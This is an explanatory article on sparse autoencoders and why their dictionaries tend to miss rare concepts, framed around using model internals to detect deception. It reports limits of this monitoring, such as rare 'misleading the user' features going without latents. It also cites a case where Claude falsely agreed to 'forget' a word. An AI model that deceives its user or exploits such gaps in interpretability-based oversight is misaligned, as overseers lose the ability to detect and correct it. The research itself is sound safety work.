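# Rare features in sparse autoencoders: whether dictionaries capture safety-relevant concepts

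## Features, sparse autoencoders and the worry about rare concepts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can understand. These parts form a **dictionary**, a long list of units of which only a few are active at any moment. Ideally, each unit represents one recognisable thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, a bug in a program or an insincere compliment. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network from its internals. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have built large dictionaries for their own models, partly in the hope of detecting things like deception from the models' internal activity. A dictionary can help with that only if it contains units for the relevant concepts. Dictionaries usually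 have units for common concepts but often lack them for rare ones, so their value for safety depends partly on how rare the dangerous concepts are.

### Activations, features and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the model computes a vector, typically a list of thousands of numbers. This vector is the layer's **activation** at that token. The individual numbers are hard to interpret. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a small model in which a single neuron (one entry of the vector) responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

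Directions are often easier to interpret than individual entries. In older work on word vectors, taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gave roughly the vector for "queen", as if one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) generalise this into the hypothesis that a network represents meaningful properties as directions, and that an activation is the sum of the directions of the properties present, each multiplied by its strength. They call such a property a **feature**. They find the word hard to define, but lean towards "a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron". Defining a feature as a concept people understand would be simpler, but it would exclude properties that a model represents but people have not discovered. Here, *concept* therefore means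 something a person has named, whether or not the model has a feature for it.

Some features may need more than one direction. For instance, a model can represent the days of the week as points on a circle. A feature that varies continuously over several dimensions in this way is called a **feature manifold**.

A vector of *n* numbers has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with *n*. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn to use this extra room to store more features than they have dimensions, which is called **superposition**. They gave a network five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four, in two opposed pairs. At 90%,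 it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Superposition causes interference between features. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is present at strength 1, a readout along its neighbour's direction gives 0.31 even though the neighbour is absent. A threshold can filter that out. But when two features that are not neighbours occur together, the absent feature between them reads 0.62, while the two present features read only 0.19 each. Superposition therefore works only if features seldom occur together. Rare features seldom occur with others, so they cause the least interference, which is a reason to expect a model to hold a great many of them.

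### How a sparse autoencoder works

With superposition, nobody can list a model's features by listing its neurons. An SAE is an attempt to undo the packing. Its encoder turns an activation *x* into a much longer vector *z*, and its decoder tries to rebuild *x* from *z*:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

E and D are matrices of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of *z* is a **latent**, and its column in D is the direction it contributes to the rebuilt activation. The number of latents is the **dictionary size**. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. A year later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*,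 Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one of 16 million on OpenAI's GPT-4.

Nobody tells the network what any latent should mean. Training only adjusts the weights to make the following loss small, on average, over billions of activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The squared distance between *x* and *x̂* measures the **reconstruction error**, the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to rebuild. The sum of the latents, called an L1 penalty, pushes most of them to zero, and the constant λ sets how much accuracy training gives up for sparsity. Designers also fix the length of D's columns or include it in the penalty. Otherwise training could shrink every latent and lengthen the columns to match, which would lower the penalty without making the latents sparser. In Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average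 token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the activations. On the last word of "The Golden Gate Bridge", the most active latents were one for that bridge, one for the word "bridge" in several languages, one for phrases containing "Golden Gate", one for "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and one for famous landmarks.

The L1 penalty shrinks active latents as well as limiting how many are active, so training systematically underestimates their sizes. Gao and colleagues avoid this with a variant called **TopK**, in which the encoder keeps the *k* largest latents and sets the rest to zero. This enforces sparsity directly, so the loss is just the squared error. However, TopK uses as many latents for a comma as for a dense technical term. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), the open collection of dictionaries for Google DeepMind's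 Gemma 2 models, instead uses JumpReLU, in which each latent has a learned threshold and the number of active latents can vary from token to token.

In any of these designs, some latents may stop firing during training. A latent is usually called **dead** if it never fires over a sample of 10 million tokens, and **alive** otherwise. About 65% of the latents in the 34-million-latent dictionary were dead, compared with 7% in Gao and colleagues' largest dictionary, which used special measures to prevent dead latents. This definition can mislabel latents for rare concepts. If a concept occurs once in a billion tokens, a latent that detects it perfectly has about a 1% chance of firing in such a sample, so it would nearly always count as dead.

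### Features are not latents

Many sources, including Templeton and colleagues and most papers before mid-2024, use "feature" for both the thing in the model and the unit in the dictionary. Lieberum and colleagues switched to "latent" for the unit to keep the two apart. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) do the same in their survey of the field, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, because a study has to establish that latents match features. The distinction matters most when people count, because designers choose a dictionary's size, so it is not an estimate of how many features the model has. Gemma Scope, for example, has more than 30 million latents across its 400-odd main dictionaries, and Lieberum and colleagues warn that many of them probably overlap.

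Latents can fail to match features in several ways. In **feature splitting**, several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one broad latent in a smaller one. For example, a San Francisco latent in the 1-million dictionary became two in the 4-million one and eleven in the 34-million one. In **feature absorption**, a general latent stops firing on cases that a more specific latent has taken over, so a latent for cities might not fire on Paris if Paris has its own latent. When a feature is a manifold, a dictionary of straight directions can only approximate the curve piece by piece, and a finer approximation takes more latents. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) examines how this affects dictionaries as they grow.

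A latent reported to represent deception can be judged by its **specificity**, which is how often deception is present when the latent fires, and its **sensitivity**, which is how often the latent fires when deception is present. The July 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, which gives these definitions, adds that specificity is much easier to measure because one only has to inspect the text on which the latent fired. Measuring sensitivity requires finding examples of the concept without relying on the latent, which is laborious when the concept is rare. The Anthropic team had a model search 160,000 snippets of text, about 20 million tokens, and still did not find enough mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge to measure the sensitivity of its latent.

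**Coverage** is the share of a list of known concepts for which a dictionary has a latent, according to a stated test. **Concept frequency** is how often a concept occurs per token in a given body of text. A dictionary's **frequency threshold** is the concept frequency at which it has a 50% chance of containing a latent for the concept.

### Zipf's law

To estimate how many concepts a threshold excludes, suppose that concepts follow Zipf's law, a pattern best known from word counts. Under this law, the *r*-th most common item in a collection occurs about 1/*r* as often as the most common one. Suppose also that the most common concept occurs once in every 10 tokens. The last column of the table then gives the expected number of occurrences in 8 billion tokens, the amount of text used to train many of the Gemma Scope dictionaries.

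| Rank of the concept | Frequency | Occurrences in 8 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 tokens | 800 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 million | 800 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 10 billion | about 1 |

Now suppose there are a billion concepts in all, and a dictionary has one perfect latent for each of the million most common. It would account for about 68% of all occurrences of concepts in the text but contain only 0.1% of the concepts. An average over tokens reflects only the 68%. Doubling the size of the dictionary would extend it only to concepts half as frequent as the rarest one it already contained.

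It is uncertain whether a language model's features follow Zipf's law. Templeton and colleagues speculate in a footnote that features follow this law, to explain why the frequency a concept needs to get a latent fell roughly in step with the rise in the number of live latents.

### Olah's dark matter

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, described the worry in "The Dark Matter of Neural Networks?", a short note in the same July 2024 bulletin. Anthropic asks readers to treat the bulletin like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. The company had recently trained a dictionary that resolved 13 million features. These are live latents in the terms used here, apparently those of the 34-million dictionary, though Templeton and colleagues put that number at about 12 million. The dictionary had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions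 about the city's small coffee shops and where its streets cross. Olah reckoned that each neighbourhood must have at least a hundred businesses, streets and parks of this kind. He concluded that the model probably has at least a hundred times more features than the dictionary had found, all of them correspondingly rarer. Taken at face value, that puts the total above a billion.

Olah gives other hints that the dictionary is missing many features. Claude can identify Chris Olah, but the dictionary was nowhere near having a latent for him. There may also be features for memorised passages, which would be very numerous and would almost never fire. Olah compares dictionary learning to a telescope that shows the brightest stars first, and most features may never be found unless someone develops a method that is orders of magnitude more efficient.

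Inferring features from knowledge is the weak step. A model that can talk about a coffee shop may not have a feature for that shop. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together pick out New York City, without a latent for the city itself. A café could likewise be represented by a combination of a street, a trade and a name. The factor of a hundred is also a guess about one area of the model's knowledge, extended to all the rest. Still, the dictionaries also lack latents for places far better known than a coffee shop. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

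Olah adds in parentheses that being rare makes a feature less important. This seems right if the aim is to explain a model's ordinary behaviour, because a feature present on one token in a billion cannot account for much of what the model does.

### The safety form of the worry

Harm need not be proportional to frequency. A state that occurs once in a billion tokens will occur about a thousand times in a trillion tokens of a model's output, and just one of those occurrences may cause serious harm. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) make this argument about dictionaries in *Decoding Dark Matter*. They write that SAEs struggle with "rare, yet crucial concepts", and that the rare features may be the ones that represent risks or safety violations. They list detecting deception among the uses they have in mind. Missing features matter most for the original goal of Elhage and colleagues, which was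 to enumerate *all* of a model's features and so establish that certain harmful mechanisms are absent, because an incomplete list cannot establish this.

The worry is really three claims, and it needs all of them:

1. Safety concepts are rare.
2. Dictionaries miss rare concepts.
3. Nobody can detect a concept that the dictionary has missed.

Safety-relevant concepts may be less rare than people tend to assume. Templeton and colleagues found latents for sycophantic praise and for secrecy in their smallest dictionary, and for treacherous turns and biological weapons in their largest. This did not surprise them, because ordinary training text contains many betrayals, yes-men and killer robots. But they also distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying. Although text about lying is common, a model's representation of the fact that it is itself misleading the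 person it is talking to might be a separate and much rarer feature.

The claim that dictionaries miss rare concepts has the best support of the three. The evidence comes from the London boroughs and from synthetic tests, where Shi and colleagues report that the features that training recovers are the ones that fire often. But "missed" can mean either that no single latent represents the concept or that the reconstructed activation has lost the information altogether. The New York example shows that the first can happen without the second.

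A concept can also be detected without a dictionary by using a **probe**, a simple classifier trained on activations with labelled examples of that concept. A probe needs no latent, but somebody must have thought of the concept and collected the examples. In one of Templeton and colleagues' experiments, Claude falsely agreed to "forget" a word, and a latent for internal conflict was active just before the reply. When they forced that latent to twice its usual maximum, Claude's reply revealed the word and said that it could not really forget. They remark that they might not have predicted this latent, and without that prediction nobody would have trained a probe for it.

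## Why dictionary training favours common concepts

Training lowers a dictionary's average loss over ordinary text, and rare concepts contribute little to that average. When latents are limited, a latent for a common concept lowers the loss more than a latent for a rare one, so the dictionary with the lowest loss leaves the rare concept out. Even with latents to spare, training may fail to form one for a rare concept, because it can learn the concept only from the few tokens where it occurs.

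### Where a limited number of latents goes

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath treat training as a budgeting problem. They assume that each latent responds to only one feature and that the directions of different features are perpendicular. The loss on a token is then the sum of the losses on the features present. Let *pᵢ* be the fraction of tokens on which feature *i* occurs, *nᵢ* the number of latents the dictionary gives it, and *Lᵢ(nᵢ)* the average loss on the feature when it occurs. The expected loss per token is:

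expected loss = p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …

The *nᵢ* must add up to the dictionary size *N*.

The simplest features are either absent or present at strength 1. If such a feature has no latent, each occurrence adds a squared error of 1. With one latent, the feature is reconstructed perfectly and each occurrence adds only the sparsity penalty λ. More latents for the same feature don't lower the loss further. A feature's first latent lowers the average loss per token by *pᵢ*(1 − λ), where *pᵢ* is the probability that the feature is present. Because 1 − λ is the same for every feature, the loss is lowest when the *N* latents represent the *N* most common features.

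For example, suppose that λ is 0.1 and that a dictionary has three latents for five features, with these invented frequencies:

| Feature | Frequency | Loss a latent saves per token |
|---|---|---|
| French text | 1 in 10 tokens | 0.09 |
| Computer code | 1 in 20 | 0.045 |
| Legal language | 1 in 50 | 0.018 |
| Chess notation | 1 in 100 | 0.009 |
| The model is misleading its user | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0009 |

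With no latents, the expected loss is 0.181. Latents for the first three features reduce it to 0.028. If the third latent represented the misleading-the-user feature instead of legal language, the loss would be about 0.045, so training favours legal language. The misleading-the-user feature gets a latent only when the dictionary has five. That fifth latent lowers the loss from 0.019 to 0.0181, a change that would be hard to notice from the loss alone.

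The argument also fits the way loss falls as dictionaries grow. If frequencies follow a power law, with *pᵢ* proportional to 1/*i*^(1+α), the loss falls in proportion to 1/*N*^α, and real dictionaries do show such power laws. This is weak support because continuous features that attract many latents could also produce a power law. The argument's assumptions are also not strictly true, since directions overlap in superposition and latents interfere with one another in feature absorption. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The ordering by frequency is therefore best read as a strong tendency.

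### A feature's strength counts, its danger does not

Features also differ in strength, and the squared error from omitting a feature grows with the square of its strength. If a feature has strength *s* and each active latent adds a fixed penalty λ, a latent for that feature reduces the loss by *p*(*s*² − λ). If the misleading-the-user feature in the example had strength 5 and the others stayed at 1, its latent would reduce the loss by 0.001 × (25 − 0.1), or about 0.025 per token, which is more than the 0.018 for legal language.

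Gao and colleagues measure a latent's importance by its average squared activation, which approximates its effect on the reconstruction error. This average depends on both how often the latent is active and how strongly. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) uses the same trade-off in a synthetic test, where some features occur on 2% of samples with a typical strength of 1 and others occur on 20% with a typical strength of 0.2. The rare features matter more by average squared strength, at 0.02 against 0.008. According to the paper, rare, strong features should dominate under BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that keeps the largest latents across a whole batch of tokens.

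A rare concept thus has a better chance of entering the dictionary if the model represents it strongly, but this advantage is limited. Gao and colleagues scale every activation to length 1 before training. A feature that usually makes up 1% of an activation's squared length could therefore gain at most a factor of about 100 from stronger representation, whereas concept frequencies can differ by factors of millions.

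The standard loss does not account for how dangerous a concept is. If a feature for a typeface and a feature for a plan to poison someone have the same frequency and strength, a latent for either reduces the loss by the same amount. Designers can reweight the loss towards rare cases, as some do for dictionaries of a narrow domain, but they have to decide in advance which cases to weight more heavily.

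### Rare features give few updates

Gradient descent computes how a small change in each of a latent's weights would alter the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. A latent at zero adds nothing to the reconstruction, and a small change in its weights normally leaves it at zero. The main loss therefore updates a latent only on tokens where it fires.

Under the default settings that Anthropic published in April 2024, a rare concept can contribute to very few updates. A run has 200,000 steps, each on a batch of up to 4,096 activations, or about 820 million activations in all. A concept that occurs once in 1,000 tokens appears about four times per batch. One that occurs once in 10 million tokens appears about 82 times in the whole run, so at least 99.9% of the steps contain no example of it. The step size also falls to zero over the last fifth of training, so examples that appear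 then change the dictionary less.

Those examples help only if some latent fires on them. Latents start in random directions, so one that responds to a rare concept probably responds to several common ones as well. The common concepts produce far more updates, which are likely to pull the latent towards them.

Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, calculate how much more slowly rare features are learned. For an isolated feature that occurs with probability ρ, the average gradient on its decoder direction is proportional to ρ. With plain gradient descent, the error in that direction shrinks as *e*^(−ηρt), where η is the learning rate and *t* is training time, so a feature half as common takes twice as long to learn. If the frequencies of a million features follow Zipf's law, the slowest direction takes at least a million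 times as long to learn as the fastest.

Most dictionaries are trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. This size is smaller for a rare feature, roughly in proportion to √ρ, so the division offsets part of the feature's disadvantage. In the million-feature case, a gap of at least a thousandfold remains. The Adam calculation assumes that the active features are known and the dictionary is close to its solution, so it shows that the optimiser compensates only partly, but it does not predict the length of a real training run.

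Larger dictionaries can make the shortage worse. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for the loss to level off grew roughly as the dictionary size to the power 0.6 for GPT-2 small and 0.65 for GPT-4. On the GPT-4 trend, doubling the dictionary size requires only about 57% more tokens. If the number of active latents per token stays fixed, the average latent then fires about a fifth fewer times over the training run. Gao and colleagues point out that the trend must break eventually, because otherwise the number of tokens that train each latent would approach zero. Enlarging a dictionary to capture concepts that are half as frequent takes twice as many tokens to provide the same number of examples of each, even if the loss levels off sooner.

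In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) use a synthetic experiment to show that dictionaries can miss rare features even when they have enough latents. They built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with frequencies from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 316,000, and trained dictionaries of 3,200 latents on them, enough for one per feature. Four dictionary designs each explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

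Infrequent updates cannot be the whole explanation either. When Korznikov and colleagues gave every feature the same frequency, 1 in 160, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three designs still recovered almost none. They attribute the difference to TopK's strict limit on active latents, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. The choice of design can therefore matter as much as how often a concept appears.

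### Dead latents and their remedies

A dead latent, the extreme case, gets no gradient from the main loss and can fire again only if changes elsewhere in the dictionary cause it to. Dead latents also mean that a concept must be more common to get a latent. If nine in ten latents are dead, a dictionary of 10 million can hold at most a million concepts, and under Zipf's law the rarest of these is ten times as common as the rarest in a dictionary with no dead latents.

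An early remedy, which Bricken and colleagues used, is resampling: at intervals, training restarts the dead latents in directions that the dictionary rebuilds badly. Gao and colleagues instead combine two measures. They start the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent at first detects the same direction that it adds to the reconstruction. The two sets of weights can then drift apart. They also add an auxiliary loss, which works as follows:

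1. Flag every latent that has not fired for 10 million tokens.
2. Compute the error that the rest of the dictionary leaves, e = x − x̂.
3. Take the flagged latents that respond most strongly to the token, typically 512 of them, and use them to build an estimate ê of that error.
4. Add ‖e − ê‖², multiplied by a small constant (typically 1/32), to the main loss.

This gives dead latents a gradient towards whatever the dictionary is missing and adds only about 10% more computation. Without either measure, up to 90% of the latents died in tests on GPT-2 small with a 2-million-latent dictionary. With both, 7% were dead in the 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4. These figures come from different models, so they are not a strict before-and-after comparison, but the tests on GPT-2 small indicate that the combination accounts for most of the improvement.

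Anthropic's April 2024 recipe initialises the encoder in the same way and raises the sparsity penalty gradually from zero over the first 5% of training. It worked for dictionaries of up to a few million latents, with fewer than 1% dead at the end of training, without resampling. But about 65% of the latents in Templeton and colleagues' 34-million-latent dictionary ended up dead, so a low proportion of dead latents at a few million does not guarantee a low proportion at 34 million.

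Some latents are dead before training begins. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) splits a latent's input into a constant part, which depends on the average activation, and a part that varies from token to token. If the average is large compared with the variation, a latent pointing away from it has a negative input on every token and never fires. The auxiliary loss cannot revive such a latent, because the latent also contributes nothing to ê, the loss's estimate of the reconstruction error. Initialising the dictionary's offset to the typical activation removes the constant part.

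In the protein model ESM3, a dictionary of 2,048 latents with this correction captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncorrected dictionary of 8,192 captured 73. Simon and colleagues could train a dictionary with no dead latents for every language model they tested, so this cause seems to matter less in language models. Gao and colleagues had already used the same correction.

Dead latents are now largely solved in smaller dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) uses an auxiliary loss and reports at most 3 dead latents out of 16,384 at its recorded checkpoints. *Aligned Training* (2026) instead constrains the weights during training, which brings the number of dead latents close to zero without resampling or an auxiliary loss in dictionaries of about 4,000 and 65,000 latents. The largest dictionaries are hundreds of times bigger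 than these.

Reviving a dead latent does not direct it to a rare concept, because the auxiliary loss is also an average over tokens and so favours whatever common structure the dictionary has not yet captured. The loss can even work against rare concepts. A latent is flagged as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens, so a good detector of a very rare concept can be flagged and then trained on unrelated errors. Gao and colleagues remark that one firing in 10 million tokens is in some sense the minimum for their latents, though the small weight on the auxiliary loss may let some fire less often. A builder looking for rarer concepts therefore has reason to lengthen the window.

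### Ultra-rare latents that are training debris

A latent that fires on one token in 100,000 may detect a rare concept, or it may be an artifact of training. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, found many such artifacts while replicating Bricken and colleagues' work in late 2023. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* describes a dictionary of 16,384 latents for a one-layer model. About 60% of the latents formed a separate cluster, each firing on fewer than one token in 10,000.

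Almost all of these latents had nearly the same encoder direction, and 95% of them fired together on one input, so they did not behave like detectors of thousands of different rare concepts. Their decoder directions were scattered, though. Nanda could not find a meaning for the shared encoder direction, and removing the whole cluster reduced the share of the model's performance that the dictionary preserved by only one percentage point, from 92% to 91%.

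A commenter on the post suggests that these latents were gradually dying. A useless latent lowers the loss by firing less, and there may be a single direction that minimises firing, so all such latents would converge on it. The process slows down because a latent's weights change only when it fires. This would explain the shared direction and the lack of meaning, but it predicts that the latents become steadily rarer. Nanda saw them become more frequent late in training, although this is hard to interpret because the rarest ones were repeatedly resampled. Gao and colleagues used a different training method and found no separate cluster of rare latents, so a large cluster probably reflects the training more than the language model.

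Deleting all rare latents would be a mistake, since some may be the ones a safety team wants. Nanda resampled every latent that fired on fewer than one token in 100,000, and notes that this prevented the dictionary from learning truly rare features. Evaluations can also miss rare features. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) examines only latents with at least 15 activating text samples in 2 million tokens. This and a second filter excluded 79% of the latents in the million-latent Gemma Scope dictionaries, so the paper examined neither the meaningless latents nor the genuine rare concepts among them.

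Several checks help to separate the two:

- **Encoder directions.** Compare each rare latent's encoder direction with the average for all rare latents. In Nanda's cluster, 97.5% had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the average, where 1 means identical directions. Detectors of different concepts should not line up like this.
- **Firing together.** Unrelated rare concepts should seldom occur on the same token, so hundreds of rare latents firing at once suggest debris.
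- **Near-duplicates.** In one Gemma Scope dictionary, Michaud and colleagues found latents whose decoder directions almost matched those of their nearest neighbours. In every such pair they examined, the neighbour was dead over more than 250 million tokens, which points to a by-product of training.
- **The text itself.** A latent for a real concept should fire on passages with something in common. Collecting 20 examples for a latent that fires once in 10 million tokens takes about 200 million tokens.

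Training a second dictionary from a different random starting point does not reliably show which latents are genuine. Nanda's meaningless direction reappeared in a second run, and a latent that does not reappear may still be genuine. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that, even across nine starting points, about 35% of latents appeared in only one dictionary, and many of these fired more often than the shared ones.

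A latent's effect on average loss is a poor test of its quality, because even a perfect detector of a very rare concept has almost no effect on the average. Training neglects rare concepts for the same reason. A better test is how much the latent improves reconstruction on the tokens where it fires.

### Newer methods that recover rarer features

BeFOND, introduced by Vafaii and colleagues, is the most direct attempt to remove the disadvantage that rare features face in training. It replaces the ordinary gradient with a natural gradient, which corrects each update for how often the latents are active. Under idealised conditions, rare and common features then learn at the same rate. BeFOND also has no encoder. It finds the active latents through repeated steps in which overlapping latents compete to explain the activation, so that evidence one latent already explains counts less for another.

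Vafaii and colleagues tested it on *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a synthetic benchmark with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Its designers estimate that these features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. Each dictionary had one latent per feature. The table gives the average F1 score on the rarest quarter of the features. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the feature is present when its latent fires) and recall (how often the latent fires when the feature is present), and a perfect score is 1.

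| Training method | F1 on the rarest quarter | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.19 | 8,092 |
| JumpReLU, modified | 0.73 | 367 |
| BatchTopK | 0.30 | 1,672 |
| BatchTopK, modified | 0.59 | 504 |
| Matryoshka | 0.41 | 5,159 |
| Matryoshka, modified | 0.85 | 495 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.82 | 2 |
| BeFOND | 0.95 | 0 |

Matryoshka trains a series of dictionaries, each containing the smaller ones. Matching pursuit chooses latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. The modified versions use a new sparsity level, a falling learning rate, and either resampling or a rule that makes every latent fire in each batch.

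These changes to existing methods recover much of the lost performance, so a poor result with a standard recipe does not show that dictionaries cannot learn rare features. However, keeping latents alive is not enough. The standard BatchTopK dictionary scored 0.30 on rare features, even though only about 10% of its latents were dead.

The benchmark is much easier than a language model because its rarest features are common enough to score on a million samples, whereas the concepts that worry safety researchers might occur once in a billion tokens. On Gemma 2 2B, a BeFOND dictionary with about 524,000 latents, trained on 50 million tokens, slightly outperformed a Gemma Scope dictionary of the same size trained on 8 billion. The average accuracy of the best single latent over 113 classification tasks was 0.789 for BeFOND and 0.774 for Gemma Scope. But those tasks don't test rare concepts, and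 50 million tokens would contain only about five examples of a concept that occurs once in 10 million. BeFOND's repeated steps also require more computation.

Better training also doesn't fix the shortage of latents. In the benchmark, every feature could have its own latent, but a large language model probably has far more features than any dictionary has latents. Even a method that minimised the standard loss perfectly would leave out the features whose latents would reduce the loss least, and most of those features are rare.

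## Estimating the dictionary size a given concept needs

A concept that occurs once in *n* tokens has about an even chance of getting its own latent in a dictionary with *n* alive latents. Templeton and colleagues found this pattern in their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet by checking hundreds of concepts, such as chemical elements and vegetables. Someone training a dictionary can therefore use a concept's frequency to estimate the size needed to capture it. However, the pattern was observed in only one layer of one model, and for concepts that are easy to count.

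### The three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues trained all three dictionaries on activations from the model's middle layer, where they expected to find abstract features. The training text resembled the model's pretraining text and contained no images and no conversations in Claude's chat format. The dictionaries differ in size and share of dead latents. The last two columns can be calculated from the first two.

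| Latents | Dead | Alive | One over the number alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million |

The largest dictionary has eight times as many latents as the middle one, but only about four times as many alive ones.

### Searching for a concept's latent

Nobody can read through millions of latents, so Templeton and colleagues started from the concept and worked towards the latent:

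1. They gave the model a short prompt ending in the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which latents were active on the last token.
2. They took the five most active latents and had Claude 3 Sonnet explain what each one fires on.
3. A human rater read the five explanations and judged whether any of them specifically named the concept, or some subset of it, as the most important part.

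An explanation like "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would fail because it mentions Feynman only as an example, while "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would barely pass.

Larger dictionaries had latents for more concepts, but even the largest had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs.

The search can miss a concept's latents or credit it with too many. It considers only the five most active latents, so it misses a latent for the concept that ranks sixth. It also counts a latent for one narrow aspect of a concept as a latent for the concept. The explanations describe the text on which a latent fires, so they cannot show whether it fires on every mention of the concept. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated the Claude study's feature extraction and steering on Llama 3.1 with open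 dictionaries. They had difficulty telling thematically similar latents apart, and a rater who reads only short explanations could have the same difficulty.

### The frequency threshold rule

To find out which concepts get a latent, Templeton and colleagues compiled lists of 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: elements, cities, animals and foods (fruits and vegetables). They chose concepts with fairly unambiguous one-word names and widely varying frequencies, and counted how often each name appeared in a sample used as a proxy for the dictionaries' training text. Elements that appeared frequently almost always had a latent, while those that appeared rarely or never did not. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts, and the frequency a concept needed to have one was similar in all four categories.

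In each dictionary, the frequency threshold was slightly below one over the number of alive latents. If *A* is the number of alive latents, the rule is:

frequency threshold ≈ 1/*A*

The relevant measure of dictionary size here is the number of alive latents, *A*, not the nominal size. When Templeton and colleagues multiplied each concept's frequency, *f*, by *A*, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided, forming an S-shape on a logarithmic frequency axis. The chance that a dictionary has a latent for a concept therefore depends on the product *f* × *A*, and reaches 50% when that product is slightly below 1.

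For example, a city that appears once in 4 million tokens has a product of about 0.26 in the smallest dictionary, 0.68 in the middle one and 2.9 in the largest. The city probably has no latent in the smallest dictionary, is close to the threshold in the middle one, and probably has a latent in the largest.

An even chance may be too low for a safety application. If a team needs latents for ten concepts that are all at the threshold, it should expect to find five. If the ten outcomes are independent, the chance of finding all ten is about 1 in 1,000. Because the curves coincide, the value of *f* × *A* that gives a 90% chance should be the same in all three dictionaries. A builder who needs that chance can read the value off the curve and increase the number of alive latents in proportion.

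The budgeting argument about training explains part of the rule. If the *A* alive latents go to the *A* most common concepts, and concept frequencies follow Zipf's law, the rarest concept with a latent has frequency *C*/*A*, where *C* is the frequency of the most common concept. This threshold halves when *A* doubles. But the argument does not explain why *C* should be close to 1. If the most common concept occurred once in 10 tokens, the largest dictionary's threshold would be about 1 in 120 million instead of 1 in 12 million. The value of *C* is an empirical finding and could differ with another training method or way of counting.

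### From a frequency to a dictionary size

Let *d* be the share of latents that die. The total number of latents needed for an even chance is then:

*N* ≈ 1 / (*f* × (1 − *d*))

The largest Claude dictionary has about 12 million alive latents, so its threshold is roughly 80 occurrences per billion tokens. A concept that occurs once per billion tokens is about 80 times rarer and needs about a billion alive latents. If 65% of latents die, the dictionary needs nearly 3 billion latents in total. If only 7% die, as in Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 dictionary, it needs about 1.1 billion.

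Both totals are extrapolations, because Templeton and colleagues observed the rule between 1 million and 12 million alive latents, and a billion is far outside that range. The share of dead latents rose from 2% to 65% as their dictionaries grew, so with the same training method it would probably exceed 65% in a dictionary of 3 billion.

The count of alive latents is uncertain because the usual test can label detectors of rare concepts as dead. For a concept at the largest dictionary's frequency threshold, 1 in 12 million tokens, a perfect detector has a 43% chance of never firing in the test sample. For a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, a perfect detector would still have a 5% chance of being labeled dead with a sample of 3 billion tokens. Real latents often also fire weakly on related text, which makes this mistake less likely.

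A larger dictionary helps capture rare concepts only if the training text contains enough examples of them, so the text has to grow along with the dictionary. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would appear only about 8 times in the text used to train many Gemma Scope dictionaries. The number of examples a latent needs is unknown, but if it were 1,000, the training text for this concept would need a trillion tokens.

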